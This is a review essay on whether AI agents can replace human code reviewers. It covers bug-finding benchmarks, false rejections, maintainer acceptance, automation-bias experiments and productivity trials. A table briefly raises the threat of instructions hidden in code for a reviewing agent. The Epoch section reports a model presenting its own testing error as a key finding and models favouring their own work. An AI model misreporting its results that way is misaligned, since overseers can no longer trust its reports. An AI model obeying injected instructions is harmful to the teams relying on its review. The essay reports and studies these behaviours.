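Kwa's elasticity is between coding and all other research work, so it doesn't directly measure how drafts combine with review. The estimate also depends on counting lines of code. Developers in a METR trial in early 2025 wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a wide margin of error. If AI inflates line counts by the same factor at Anthropic, useful code rose by a factor of about 4.4 instead of eight, and an elasticity of 0.25 would require coding to be only about 31 times faster.

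## Tests of whether models can do the reviewer's job

Human review would stop limiting output if models could take it over. Monperrus argues in *The End of Code Review* that models are already good enough, and some companies have acted on similar reasoning. The paper makes the strongest case for replacing human reviewers, but it reports no new experiment. Several benchmarks from 2026 can be used to check parts of its argument.

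### The case against mandatory review

Monperrus claims that agents can serve every purpose of review more cheaply than people can. A human reviewer usually reads the changed lines, while an agent can also read the whole file, the tests and the history of each function, at any hour and without tiring. It can enforce naming conventions and explain any part of the code to a newcomer on request. Monperrus lists keeping a team aware of changes as one purpose of review but says almost nothing about it. He concedes that teams may lose informal conversations, and suggests pair programming and mentoring to replace them.

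He calls the usual arrangement, in which agents write code and people must review it, a dead end. An agent can produce hundreds of lines of plausible code with an error that nobody would notice without running the tests or tracing data through the program. The reviewer approves the code because it looks right and the tests pass, and the review queue grows as the agents get faster. He would have an independent agent review the code and show a person only a summary of what the agents agreed on. The person would supervise, stepping in when the agents were unsure or the change was risky enough.

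Finally, he argues that as agents catch more defects, fewer are left for a person to find, but reading the code takes just as long. He says review takes 10 to 15% of developers' working hours, citing the Google study by Sadowski and colleagues, but the study's average of 3.2 hours a week is only about 8% of a 40-hour week. He thinks human review is no longer worth the time for small features, bug fixes, dependency updates and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does).

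Monperrus would still have people approve high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable. He would also have them approve changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has seen. That last exception could cover a lot of work at companies that rarely write down what customers want.

He answers five objections in the paper.

| Objection | Monperrus's reply |
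|---|---|
| An agent may silently approve a defect it does not recognise | Require several agents to agree, and train them to report when they are unsure |
| An agent may overlook the same security flaws it tends to write | Have models specialised in security approve security-sensitive code |
| An attacker can hide instructions to the reviewing agent in the code | No complete defence exists, so companies must plan for such attacks |
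| Only people can judge whether a change suits the long-term design | Design documents and separate architecture reviews do this better than reading each change |
| Someone must answer for ethical and legal consequences | Ethics belongs in requirements and monitoring, and companies already rely on automatic checks without naming a person for each verdict |

The reply about accountability is not fully convincing. Most of the automatic checks he mentions block bad changes, and a person usually still approves the changes that pass. An agent that could approve changes would remove that person from the process.

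His main evidence of ability is that the best agents resolve more than 80% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a collection of real issues from open-source Python projects. Each task describes the problem to be fixed, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent can notice problems nobody has pointed out, as a reviewer must. The studies of model reviewers that he relies on most are from 2022 and 2023. He acknowledges that without a controlled comparison on known defects, claims about whether agents or people review better rest on indirect evidence.

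### How many known bugs agents find

In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested review agents on known defects. In a "lights-off" software factory, agents write and review the code with little or no human supervision.

The researchers collected 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects, each containing a bug that people had confirmed and fixed. A reviewer had pointed out the bug before the merge in half of them, while in the other half someone had reported it afterwards and the researchers traced the repaired lines back to the pull request that introduced it. They used language models to filter out style comments and vague reports, then checked 40 cases by hand and judged 37 valid. They also collected 800 cases from two very large private codebases at one company.

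Each agent received the code, the proposed change and its description, but no hint that there was a bug. It listed its findings in order of severity, and three language models voted on whether any finding matched the known bug. The table gives the share of bugs in the open-source projects that appeared in an agent's top five findings.

| Model | Bugs that reviewers had caught | Bugs that reviewers had missed | Average |
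|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 57.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 58.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% |

The best result rose from 47.7% to 71.9% between February and July 2026. A review by Opus 5 cost about $3 and took about ten minutes.

Yang and colleagues compare the 71.9% with 50% for human reviewers. They chose half the bugs from those that reviewers had caught, so the 50% is not a measured catch rate. They did find about equal numbers of caught and missed bugs, but neither count includes bugs that nobody ever noticed.

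The two middle columns are more informative. Opus 5 found almost two-thirds of the bugs that reviewers had missed, which is a strong reason to add an agent. It also missed a fifth of the bugs that reviewers had caught, and those bugs would be lost if the agent replaced the reviewers. Together, reviewers and Opus 5 would have found 82.1% of the bugs. This assumes that reviewers would find the same bugs while seeing the agent's comments, which controlled experiments have put in doubt.

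The same figures can be used to roughly test the claim about cost. Human reviewers had caught about 36% of the bugs that Opus 5 missed. In the earlier invented example, 2% of changes contained an error costing $20,000, and a human review cost $50. If Opus 5 had already removed 71.9% of those errors, a human review would save only about $41 per change, less than it cost. If each error cost $30,000, the review would save about $61 and still be worthwhile. Monperrus could therefore be right about many routine changes but wrong about those where errors are moderately expensive, even at the same company.

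This calculation leaves out false alarms, which Yang and colleagues did not measure. Opus 5 listed about six findings per review, and the researchers checked only whether one of them matched the known bug. The rest could be real bugs that nobody had recorded, trivial points or mistakes, and a company that lets an agent block changes needs to know which they are.

Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were the newest models in the test, but other models have since overtaken both. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol on a general index of ability from the research group Epoch AI. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are newer still and would probably find more of the bugs, but the benchmark results do not include them.

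### Where agents fail and what people should read

All the models did worse on the private codebases, by up to 25.5%. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. Finding the others required knowledge of the project, a look at other files or a test run. The smaller share of visible bugs explained about 20% of the performance gap. Models may also lack specialist knowledge of a private product, and their training data may have included some of the public projects' later fixes.

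Agents were also less likely to find a bug if the change was large, mixed several kinds of files or was itself a bug fix. Yang and colleagues suggest that with a bug fix, the agent focuses more on whether the fix works and less on what else the fix might break.

Agents using the six strongest models opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of reviews and commented on that file in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They mostly read and searched, and only 8% of their steps involved running code. Opus 5 ran code more often than most and found a few bugs that way. In one case, it installed the tools it needed and built part of the project to prove that a file was missing from the finished program.

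People were better than agents at catching maintainability problems, meaning code that works but is hard to change later. They were worse at catching severe bugs, though the way the researchers found the bugs may exaggerate this. Minor bugs that escape review may never be reported, so the missed bugs that the researchers found probably include an unusually large share of severe ones.

Yang and colleagues conclude that current evidence supports lights-off operation only for narrow changes that can do little harm. For consequential changes, they want an accountable person to make the final decision. They advise teams to:

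- spend more human and agent effort on large or mixed changes, and split them where possible
- keep people responsible for maintainability and the project's values
- give agents written knowledge about the codebase, and tell them to look for problems they tend to neglect, such as poor usability
- build a similar benchmark from their own past bugs and repeat it as models change

The last point matters most for a company with private code, because a score from public projects may be much too high for it.

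### Correct code that models reject

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, did measure false alarms, though on older models and much simpler code. They took more than 700 small programming tasks, each with one correct and one buggy solution, and asked five models whether each solution met the task's written description, without letting them run the code. One prompt asked only for a yes or no. Another also asked for an explanation, and the fullest prompt also asked for a corrected version if the answer was no.

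The table shows the results for three of the models on HumanEval, one of the three sets of tasks.

| Model | Correct code rejected, yes or no only | Correct code rejected, fullest prompt | Buggy code accepted, yes or no only | Buggy code accepted, fullest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 5.5% |

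The most elaborate prompt, though meant to encourage careful reasoning, mainly made the models stricter. They accepted buggy code less often but rejected correct code far more often. On MBPP, a larger set of tasks, GPT-4o's false rejection rate rose from 35.9% to 87.9%. Adding only a request for an explanation had mixed effects, and slightly lowered Gemini's false rejection rate on HumanEval.

Half the solutions in this experiment were buggy, which makes false alarms look less troublesome than they would be at work. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 changes are bad, and a model with Claude Sonnet 4.5's error rates under the simplest prompt reviews them all. It would reject nearly all of the 20 bad changes and about 257 good ones, so only about one rejection in 14 would be correct. Someone would have to sort through the rejections, which would mean doing much of the review the model was meant to replace.

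In 48.2% of the false rejections with a stated reason, the model claimed the logic was wrong, often without giving an input that would make the code fail. In another 14.1%, it invented a requirement. Some rejections may be more reasonable than they look, because a short description can fail to specify how to handle a case that the official solution handles in only one way. Jin and Chen propose running both the original code and the model's correction on tests before acting on a rejection.

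GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025, so both are several generations behind current models. Agents can now also run the code they review, although Yang and colleagues found that they seldom do. The exact rates are therefore out of date, but no study has measured newer models as directly, so we can't assume that their false alarms are rare.

### Passing the tests and getting merged

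SWE-bench counts an agent's patch as a success if it passes a project's tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examines whether maintainers would accept such patches. Four active maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches written by five models and 47 human patches that their projects had merged. They were not told whether a person or a model had written each patch.

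The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. On this adjusted scale, the models' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below their test pass rate. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

Some rejected patches did not fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, and this second kind made up a larger share of the rejections for later Claude models. A company that replaced human review with tests alone would accept both kinds. METR did not test whether a review agent would have caught them.

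The test differed from normal code review in some ways. Unlike human contributors, the agents had one attempt and could not respond to comments. The maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks, and may have recognised some of the old human patches. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems and does not claim that agents are incapable of passing review.

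The 68% figure is also evidence that human review is inconsistent. Maintainers rejected nearly a third of the patches that they or another maintainer had previously merged, so a model that disagrees with a human reviewer is not necessarily wrong.

The newest models in the study were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. A November 2026 METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The test-based scores have problems too. *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified, the checked version that METR used, no longer measured progress at the frontier. Its reasons included flawed tests and contamination, meaning that models may have seen the answers in training. Newer benchmarks try to include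 the maintainer's judgement. One example is FrontierCode, which the AI company Cognition built with more than 20 maintainers (AI Beat, 2026).

### Real tasks at Epoch AI

The most recent models have been tested on office work, which is less closely related to code review. Staff at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, gave models tasks from their own jobs, such as planning research and designing charts, and graded the results by the standard they apply to employees. In October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

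When a model scores 65%, a person can still have more than 35% of the work left, because someone must find the faults. Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected or sent back every output if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these empty runs as a key finding about the models. A reviewer who read only the conclusions would probably have missed the mistake.

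*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. None of the six, including the two that led Epoch's general ability index, met the staff standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data center. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, a serious fault in a reviewer.

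This is a small set of tasks at one organisation, and little of it resembles engineering. The standard is demanding, but models sometimes meet it. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

### When the writer and the reviewer make the same mistake

Suppose an agent writes 1,000 changes, 20 of which contain a serious error, and the reviewing model catches 70% of errors in general. The company would expect six bad changes to get through. Now suppose 10 of the 20 errors come from a misunderstanding that both models share, and the reviewer catches only one of those. If it still catches seven of the other 10, then 12 bad changes get through, twice as many as expected.

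The benchmark by Yang and colleagues does not measure how well a model finds errors made by a similar model, because its pull requests go back to 2015 and people must have written much of the code. Monperrus lists this as an open question.

There is some evidence that models share blind spots. In a case from Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request description both said it behaved correctly. In another case, Opus 5 used the faulty line as the standard for judging the rest of the file. This could be a particular danger with agent-written changes, because an agent whose code and tests share a misunderstanding, as in the postcode example, may repeat it in the comments and description. A reviewer would then find the code, tests, comments and description consistent with one another.

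Jin and Chen found a similar pattern in false alarms. The same four kinds of mistaken objection were the most common for all five models, even though each model came from a different company.

Monperrus suggests requiring several agents to agree, and Yang and colleagues tried something similar by combining reviews. Combining three reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol raised the share of bugs in the top five findings from 57.3% to 60.8%, while combining reviews from three different models reached 59.8%. Each approach cost more than three times as much as a single review. It is discouraging that mixing models gave no advantage, but the experiment did not directly test whether reviewers share the writer's errors, because none of the three models had written the code. A security specialist may not help either if it is built on the same model as the writer, which is why British structural engineers want checkers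 to avoid any tool based on the designer's model.

A company can reduce the risk by giving the reviewing agent the customer's original request and withholding the writer's description of the change. It can also require the agent to run the code on cases that the writer did not choose. To test whether a different model makes a better reviewer, the company could collect confirmed errors from its own coding agent and compare how many each model catches.

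## Controlled experiments with engineers

A reviewer who sees a model's list of problems may stop looking for others. If so, a person and an agent together would catch fewer bugs than the benchmark by Yang and colleagues implies. Controlled experiments can test this because researchers decide which reviewers get a model's help and can plant known errors in the code. Similar experiments have tested whether engineers finish sooner with a model and whether they learn less.

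Most of these experiments used models far behind current ones, and some had very few participants.

### Starting from a model's review

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) asked 29 developers to review Java and Python programs of 75 to 528 lines. All had worked in industry, and they averaged 11 years of programming experience. The researchers planted 48 faults in the programs, including misleading documentation, duplicated code and logic errors, such as using base 8 instead of 16 to convert numbers to hexadecimal.

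The developers reviewed programs under three conditions, with 24 reviews in each. In one, they started from scratch. In another, they started from a review by GPT-4, whose comments they could keep, edit or delete. In the third, they started from a review that named every planted fault. The researchers had written this review but told the developers that a tool had generated it, to simulate a reviewer much better than any model of the time.

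| | No help | GPT-4's review | Perfect review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found, median | 50% | 50% | Usually 100% |
| All issues reported, average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Time, median | 37 minutes | 42 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Confidence out of 5, average | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

With GPT-4's reviews, the developers identified 50% of the planted faults, the same as with no help, even though those reviews named 42% of the faults on average. They would have identified about 71% if they had still found half of all the faults themselves, independently of the ones GPT-4 had named. Part of the shortfall is expected, because both will find an obvious fault. But the developers also mostly stayed near the lines that GPT-4 had commented on, and their reviews covered 371 different lines in total, compared with 484 when they had no help.

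The reviewers kept an average of 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised, which accounts for their longer lists. Most of these extra issues were minor. In one case, GPT-4 described a method's logic as sound but suggested adding comments to explain it. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3. On average, they rated the planted faults 2.2, the other issues found by unaided reviewers 1.8, and GPT-4's other issues 1.6.

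Reviews with help took longer than reviews without it, though the differences were not statistically significant. Tufano and colleagues think that the developers spent the time understanding each comment and checking it against the code. Even developers given the perfect review saved no time. That condition is the most relevant today, since GPT-4 is obsolete, and its result suggests that a better model could greatly increase the number of faults a review catches without making the review quicker, as long as a person checks every comment. The experiment did not test a nearly perfect review, where a person might accept a good list and miss the one serious fault it omits.

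Tufano and colleagues found that GPT-4 did not help reviewers find serious faults, but they acknowledge that the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference. The standard error in their statistical model implies that GPT-4's review could have anywhere from halved to doubled the odds of finding a planted fault. For a fault that half of unaided reviewers find, the chance with GPT-4's help could be anywhere from one third to two thirds.

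The experiment also provides a measured catch rate to replace the invented 40% used earlier in the cost rule. Unaided developers found about half of the planted faults in small, self-contained programs. Developers without the perfect review found every fault in only 12 of 48 reviews. Catch rates at work could well be lower, because these developers had no queue of other changes waiting and most of the programs contained several faults.

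Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the model's review only after the person has finished their own. They did not test this order, and engineers may not like it. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar with two versions of a review tool. One gave developers a model's review at the start, and the other answered questions when they asked. Developers generally preferred the first, which is more likely to narrow their search, although their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

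Tufano and colleagues also cite an experiment with 85 participants in which existing review comments helped people find types of bug they would otherwise have overlooked. In another experiment, with 106 participants, people were more likely to find a bug if its file came early in the review. A tool that points to the wrong place uses up some of a reviewer's limited attention.

### Fixes shown to reviewers at Meta

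Meta tested the effect on reviewers' time at a much larger scale. In late 2024, before fully releasing a tool that drafts fixes in response to review comments, the company ran two randomised trials. Maddila and colleagues call them safety trials because they tested whether the tool did any harm. GPT-4o wrote the fixes, and a control group got none.

In the first trial, reviewers saw the drafted fixes next to their own comments. In the second, the fixes were collapsed, so reviewers had to click to see them. Authors saw them as before.

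| Change compared with no drafted fixes | Reviewers saw the fixes | Fixes collapsed for reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Time a change spent in review | +5.5% | +0.4% |
| Time reviewers spent looking at it | +6.7% | +1.2% |
| Time from publication to closing | +3.0% | +0.3% |

Only the first two increases in the first trial were statistically significant (the paper's text gives the second as 5.5%). Reviewers told Meta that they felt obliged to check any drafted fix before approving the change, so they were reviewing the model's code as well as the author's. The company withdrew the feature and brought it back with the fixes collapsed. Authors then applied the fixes for 10.5% of the comments that called for one, about the same as the 10.7% before.

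A 6.7% increase in review time would add about 13 minutes to the 3.2 hours a week that Google's developers spent on review. That is small for one person, but it adds up across tens of thousands of engineers. Much of the work also served no purpose, because authors applied only about a fifth of the fixes they saw.

Collapsing the fixes may not have removed all of the added viewing time. The second trial's published p-value for viewing time implies a range from about 4% less to 7% more, which includes the increase found in the first trial. Both trials measured time but not errors, so the extra checking may have stopped some bad fixes. Maddila and colleagues argue that the code's author should check the fix anyway, since the author is responsible for the code. Google made the opposite choice and let reviewers reject its model's edits, but it has not published the effect on their time.

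### Labels that name a model as the author

Researchers can test directly for automation bias by showing people the same code with different labels, so that any difference in their judgement must come from the label.

In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers review the same four pieces of code in late 2025. For each piece, a label gave the author's rank as either the most junior level or principal engineer, and the description stated whether the author had used AI. The AI statement made no detectable difference to ratings of the code or its author, but engineers rated identical code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when they thought a junior colleague had written it. They left about as many comments either way.

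Almost all of these engineers (97.8%) used AI to write code, which may explain the result. Butler and colleagues cite a study at a large Chinese technology company where reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent, but only reviewers who had not taken up AI themselves did so. The researchers did not check whether each Microsoft engineer had noticed the statement, so some may have missed it. The Microsoft study measured opinions rather than bugs found. Some participants left no comments even on code with planted bugs, so the researchers began requiring at least one comment partway through the study.

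Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiment on actual decisions, reported in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*. They asked 385 participants to accept or reject a proposed code revision. The revision was correct for some and wrong for others, the code was simple or complex, and a label credited the revision to a person or to AI. Participants accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex, but the label had no statistically supported effect.

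Reviewers seem to look longer at code labelled as model-written. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code before coding assistants became available, but the researchers marked some passages as the work of a fictional model and added an invented prompt. Participants spent up to 60% longer looking at the marked passages when the code was more complex. The length of their eye movements, which the researchers used as a sign of thoroughness, did not change. Fourteen participants used the prompt in their review, either as a requirement to check the code against or as background. The study did not measure whether looking longer helped participants find more bugs.

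Smaller studies of students have had mixed results. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes one from before language models, in which 37 students accepted changes slightly less often when the changes were labelled as machine-made. In another, 28 students repairing code put more effort into some kinds of checking, and did better, when they knew that a model had written the code.

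None of these experiments found that people were more lenient towards code because they were told a machine had written it. This is some evidence against automation bias in the strict sense, but not against the broader worry that people accept wrong output. In the experiment by Singh and colleagues, participants accepted wrong output more often when the code was hard to understand, regardless of who was said to have written it. A company that wants better checking would probably gain more from making code changes smaller and simpler than from labelling machine-written code.

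The way a model presents its code can also affect how much of it programmers use. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, Li, Treude and Turel (2025) gave 173 programmers AI-written JavaScript solutions to a coding problem, with or without explanatory comments, and measured how closely the programmers' own submissions resembled them. The comments influenced how much of the code programmers adopted, regardless of their expertise, even though comments don't change what a program does.

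A short experiment also can't reproduce months of work with a tool that is nearly always right, because participants expect to find a problem. None of these experiments tested a supervisor who had seen 500 good changes in a row.

### When a person and a model do worse together

Experiments in other fields suggest when a human check adds accuracy. In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the pair did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Pairs tended to lose accuracy on decisions and to gain on tasks of creating something. They also tended to gain when the person was better than the AI, and to lose when the AI was better.

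One explanation is that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the machine. Code review consists mostly of decisions, so the pattern is a concern for companies whose models now find bugs better than their reviewers do, because a reviewer who can dismiss the model's findings may dismiss correct ones.

The meta-analysis is now mainly of historical interest, because it covers experiments from before coding agents, mostly on people who were not engineers. The later experiment by Tufano and colleagues only partly agrees with it. Unaided developers found 50% of the planted faults and GPT-4 found 42%, but the two together did no better than the developers alone, also finding 50%. Developers given the perfect review kept almost every correct comment, so there was little sign of them rejecting good advice. That may be because a specific comment about a specific line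 is much easier to check than a model's verdict on a whole safety analysis would be.

### Time with and without a model

Whether models save effort depends partly on how much checking their output needs, and trials of coding tools have given very different answers.

| Trial | People and work | Tool | Measured effect | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers | 95 developers, one small web server | Early Copilot | 56% faster | 21% to 89% |
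| Three companies | 4,867 developers, their normal work | Early Copilot | 26% more tasks completed | About 6% to 46% |
| Google | 96 engineers, one assigned task | Google's AI assistant | 16% less time | Not significant after adjustment |
| METR, early 2025 | 16 developers, 246 tasks in their own projects | Mainly Cursor | 19% more time | 2% to 39% more |
| METR follow-up | 57 developers, over 800 tasks | Later tools | 4% less time | 15% less to 9% more |

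The claim that Copilot makes programmers 56% faster comes from the trial of freelancers. According to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), everyone had the same self-contained task, writing a web server in JavaScript. Dubach (2026), in *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, adds that only 35 people completed it and that the trial did not assess code quality. A standard task with no existing code to understand is close to ideal for a model.

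The three company experiments, by Cui and colleagues, are better evidence about ordinary work, because developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company did their usual jobs with or without access to Copilot. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) reports that less experienced developers gained the most. Dubach reports no significant increase among developers with above-median time at their company. However, the experiments counted completed tasks, not hours. The count would also rise if developers split their work into smaller tasks, and it excludes any extra time colleagues spent on review.

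Maddila and colleagues summarise the Google trial, in which engineers took 96 minutes with an AI assistant and 114 without. The effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for factors such as how long engineers had worked at the company and how much they usually coded.

Unlike the web server experiment, METR's trial used real tasks from mature projects. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still thought it had cut their time by 20%. On a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, a developer would expect to take 76 minutes with it, actually take 119, and then believe AI had saved about 30.

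The developers spent some of their time on output they did not use. According to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), they accepted less than 44% of the code the tool generated and spent 9% of their time cleaning up AI code. A developer who already knows what to change in a familiar project may take longer to explain the task and reject bad attempts than to write the code.

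Sixteen people are too few to settle how large the slowdown was, and they used tools from early 2025. The gap between felt and measured speed matters because many companies judge coding tools by asking engineers how much time they save. If experienced developers can be wrong about whether a tool sped them up or slowed them down minutes after finishing a task, their answers can't replace measurement. People can also misjudge the quality of their code. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment on security-related programming in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but felt more confident that it was secure. In the review experiment by Tufano and colleagues, however, the model's help barely changed people's confidence.

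A trial in robotics also found no time saving at first. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) compared developers at a company who used an agent with colleagues who did not. On the first of two days, those with the agent took at least as long on every task. On one task with a 60-minute limit, both developers with the agent ran out of time, while the two without it finished in 38 and 42 minutes. Nobody finished a documentation task in time, but the agent did help, as both versions written with it partly met the requirements and neither of the others did. The developers complained most often about the agent's errors, then about the difficulty of using it and checking its results. Each comparison had only two people per side, so one fast or slow developer could account for most of the difference.

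Most of these trials timed only the person doing the task. Suppose a change takes four hours to write and one to review, and a model cuts the writing by 20%, or 48 minutes. If the reviewer then needs an extra half hour, the company saves only 18 minutes. It may even end up worse off if its reviewers have no time to spare.

### Developers who avoid working without AI

METR's follow-up did not settle whether newer tools had removed the slowdown. Its central estimate was that tasks took 4% less time with AI, but the range includes both a useful saving and a modest slowdown. Dubach calls the −4% figure a slowdown, but a plus sign meant more time in the first trial, so the minus sign should mean less time here.

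The larger problem was who took part and what they worked on. Dubach reports that METR changed the design in February 2026 after finding that 30 to 50% of developers were avoiding work without AI. A randomised trial needs some work done without the tool, and the developers who benefit most from the tool are likely to be the most reluctant to do that work. Those who do take part can cause the same problem by holding back the tasks that would be most tedious by hand.

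Suppose, for example, that developers have 100 tasks that would each take an hour by hand. AI halves the time on 50 of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 25% overall. If the developers hold back 40 of the tasks on which AI helps, the trial contains 10 of those and 50 of the others, and it measures a saving of only about 8%. Even perfect random assignment would not correct this underestimate, because the missing tasks never entered the trial. Adding more participants would not correct it either if they also held back such tasks.

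METR concluded that AI probably did make developers more productive by early 2026. This is reasonable because this kind of selection would hide a benefit, but the trial can't show how large the benefit is. The developers' reluctance doesn't measure it either, since participants in the first trial would also have had reason to keep a tool they believed was saving them time.

The problem will probably get worse as agents improve, because fewer engineers will agree to work without them. Researchers can still compare two tools, or two ways of using one tool, as Meta did with its drafted fixes. These comparisons would answer many questions about review, where a company mostly needs to know whether engineers should see a model's comments before or after reading the code.

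### What people learn when a model writes the code

An engineer who saves time by using a model may understand less as a result. Shen and Tamkin tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a randomised study that Anthropic published in January 2026. They asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the whole solution, and the other half worked without it. Everyone then took a quiz on the ideas they had just used.

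The engineers with the assistant scored 50% on average, and those without it scored 67%. The gap was statistically significant and was largest on questions about debugging. The assistant saved about two minutes, but that difference was not statistically significant. Engineers who had the assistant also made fewer errors while working, so they got less practice at finding and fixing them.

Engineers who had the assistant write everything tended to score badly, while those who asked it to explain the ideas, or questioned it about the code it had written, did much better. But the engineers chose how to use the assistant, so the difference could come from who they were. Someone keen to understand the library would probably ask more questions and also score higher.

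The study covers one session with an unfamiliar library, followed immediately by a quiz, so it can't show whether the gap would last or whether experienced engineers lose skills they already have. Anthropic sells coding assistants, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

Reviewers of model output most need to be able to find errors in code that someone else has written. In the experiments by Cui and colleagues, Copilot increased output most among less experienced developers, who also have the most left to learn. A company could therefore see its largest gains among the junior engineers it will later depend on to review the work of agents. It could have them write some code without a model, or explain a generated change to a colleague before submitting it. Shen and Tamkin's study gives some reason to expect these practices to help, but it did not test them.

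## One company's review records before and after a productivity target

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses one company's records to trace what happened to review when the company kept producing more code than its reviewers could read. An experiment that lasts an hour or a few days can't show this across a whole company.

The company, which the researchers agreed not to name, has several hundred engineers and sells customer-support software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer emailed the engineers a goal of doubling productivity through AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for coding tools and did not limit how many people used them or how much. Its records run from January 2024 to April 2026 and contain 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, along with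 logs of how much each developer used Cursor and Claude Code. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

### Comparing developers with their own past

Developers who adopted AI early were already submitting far more pull requests than their colleagues, so simply comparing users with non-users would overstate the tools' effect. The researchers instead compared each developer's monthly pull requests before and after first using AI, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same over those months.

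Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 27 after starting with Claude Code, a rise of 35%. If colleagues whose habits had not changed went from 20 to 22 in the same period, the developer's output would probably have risen by 10% anyway. The effect of adoption is then 1.35 ÷ 1.10, a rise of about 23%. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design, and here it is "staggered" because developers started at different times. The analysis used 451 developers who adopted a tool and 113 with no adoption recorded in the logs.

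The method assumes that without the tool, adopters' output would have changed in the same way as their colleagues'. Output was roughly flat in the months before adoption, which supports the assumption, but some developers may have decided to work harder in the same month they started using the tool. Also, 36 of the 113 apparent non-users in the comparison group submitted at least one pull request that the company had labelled as AI-written, which probably makes the measured effect too small.

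### A doubling in the tenth month

The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, ten months after the announcement. Little of this increase came directly from the announcement. In the simplest model, output rose by about 10% at the announcement and by 42% when a developer adopted AI. When the model also includes each developer's accumulated AI-written code, the change at the announcement is no longer distinguishable from zero.

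After controlling for everything that affected all developers in a given month, output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and it was higher among developers who had used it more over time. He and colleagues' main estimate is a total gain of 1.46 times at the usage levels of April 2026. Heavy users roughly tripled their output, average users gained between 5% and 26%, and light users gained nothing. Productive people may use the tools more, so these differences don't prove that heavier use causes larger gains.

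Time since adoption alone made less difference. The paper's month-by-month estimates with the same controls are 1.32 times at three months, 1.27 at six and 1.41 at nine, although its discussion mentions a doubling after about nine months. A stricter method, which compares adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, gives smaller effects that are no longer statistically significant from the sixth month on.

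A gain of 1.46 times explains only part of the company-wide doubling. The remaining factor of about 1.4 is a rise that users and non-users shared. It could come from pressure to meet the target, AI use missing from the logs, or changes to the review process.

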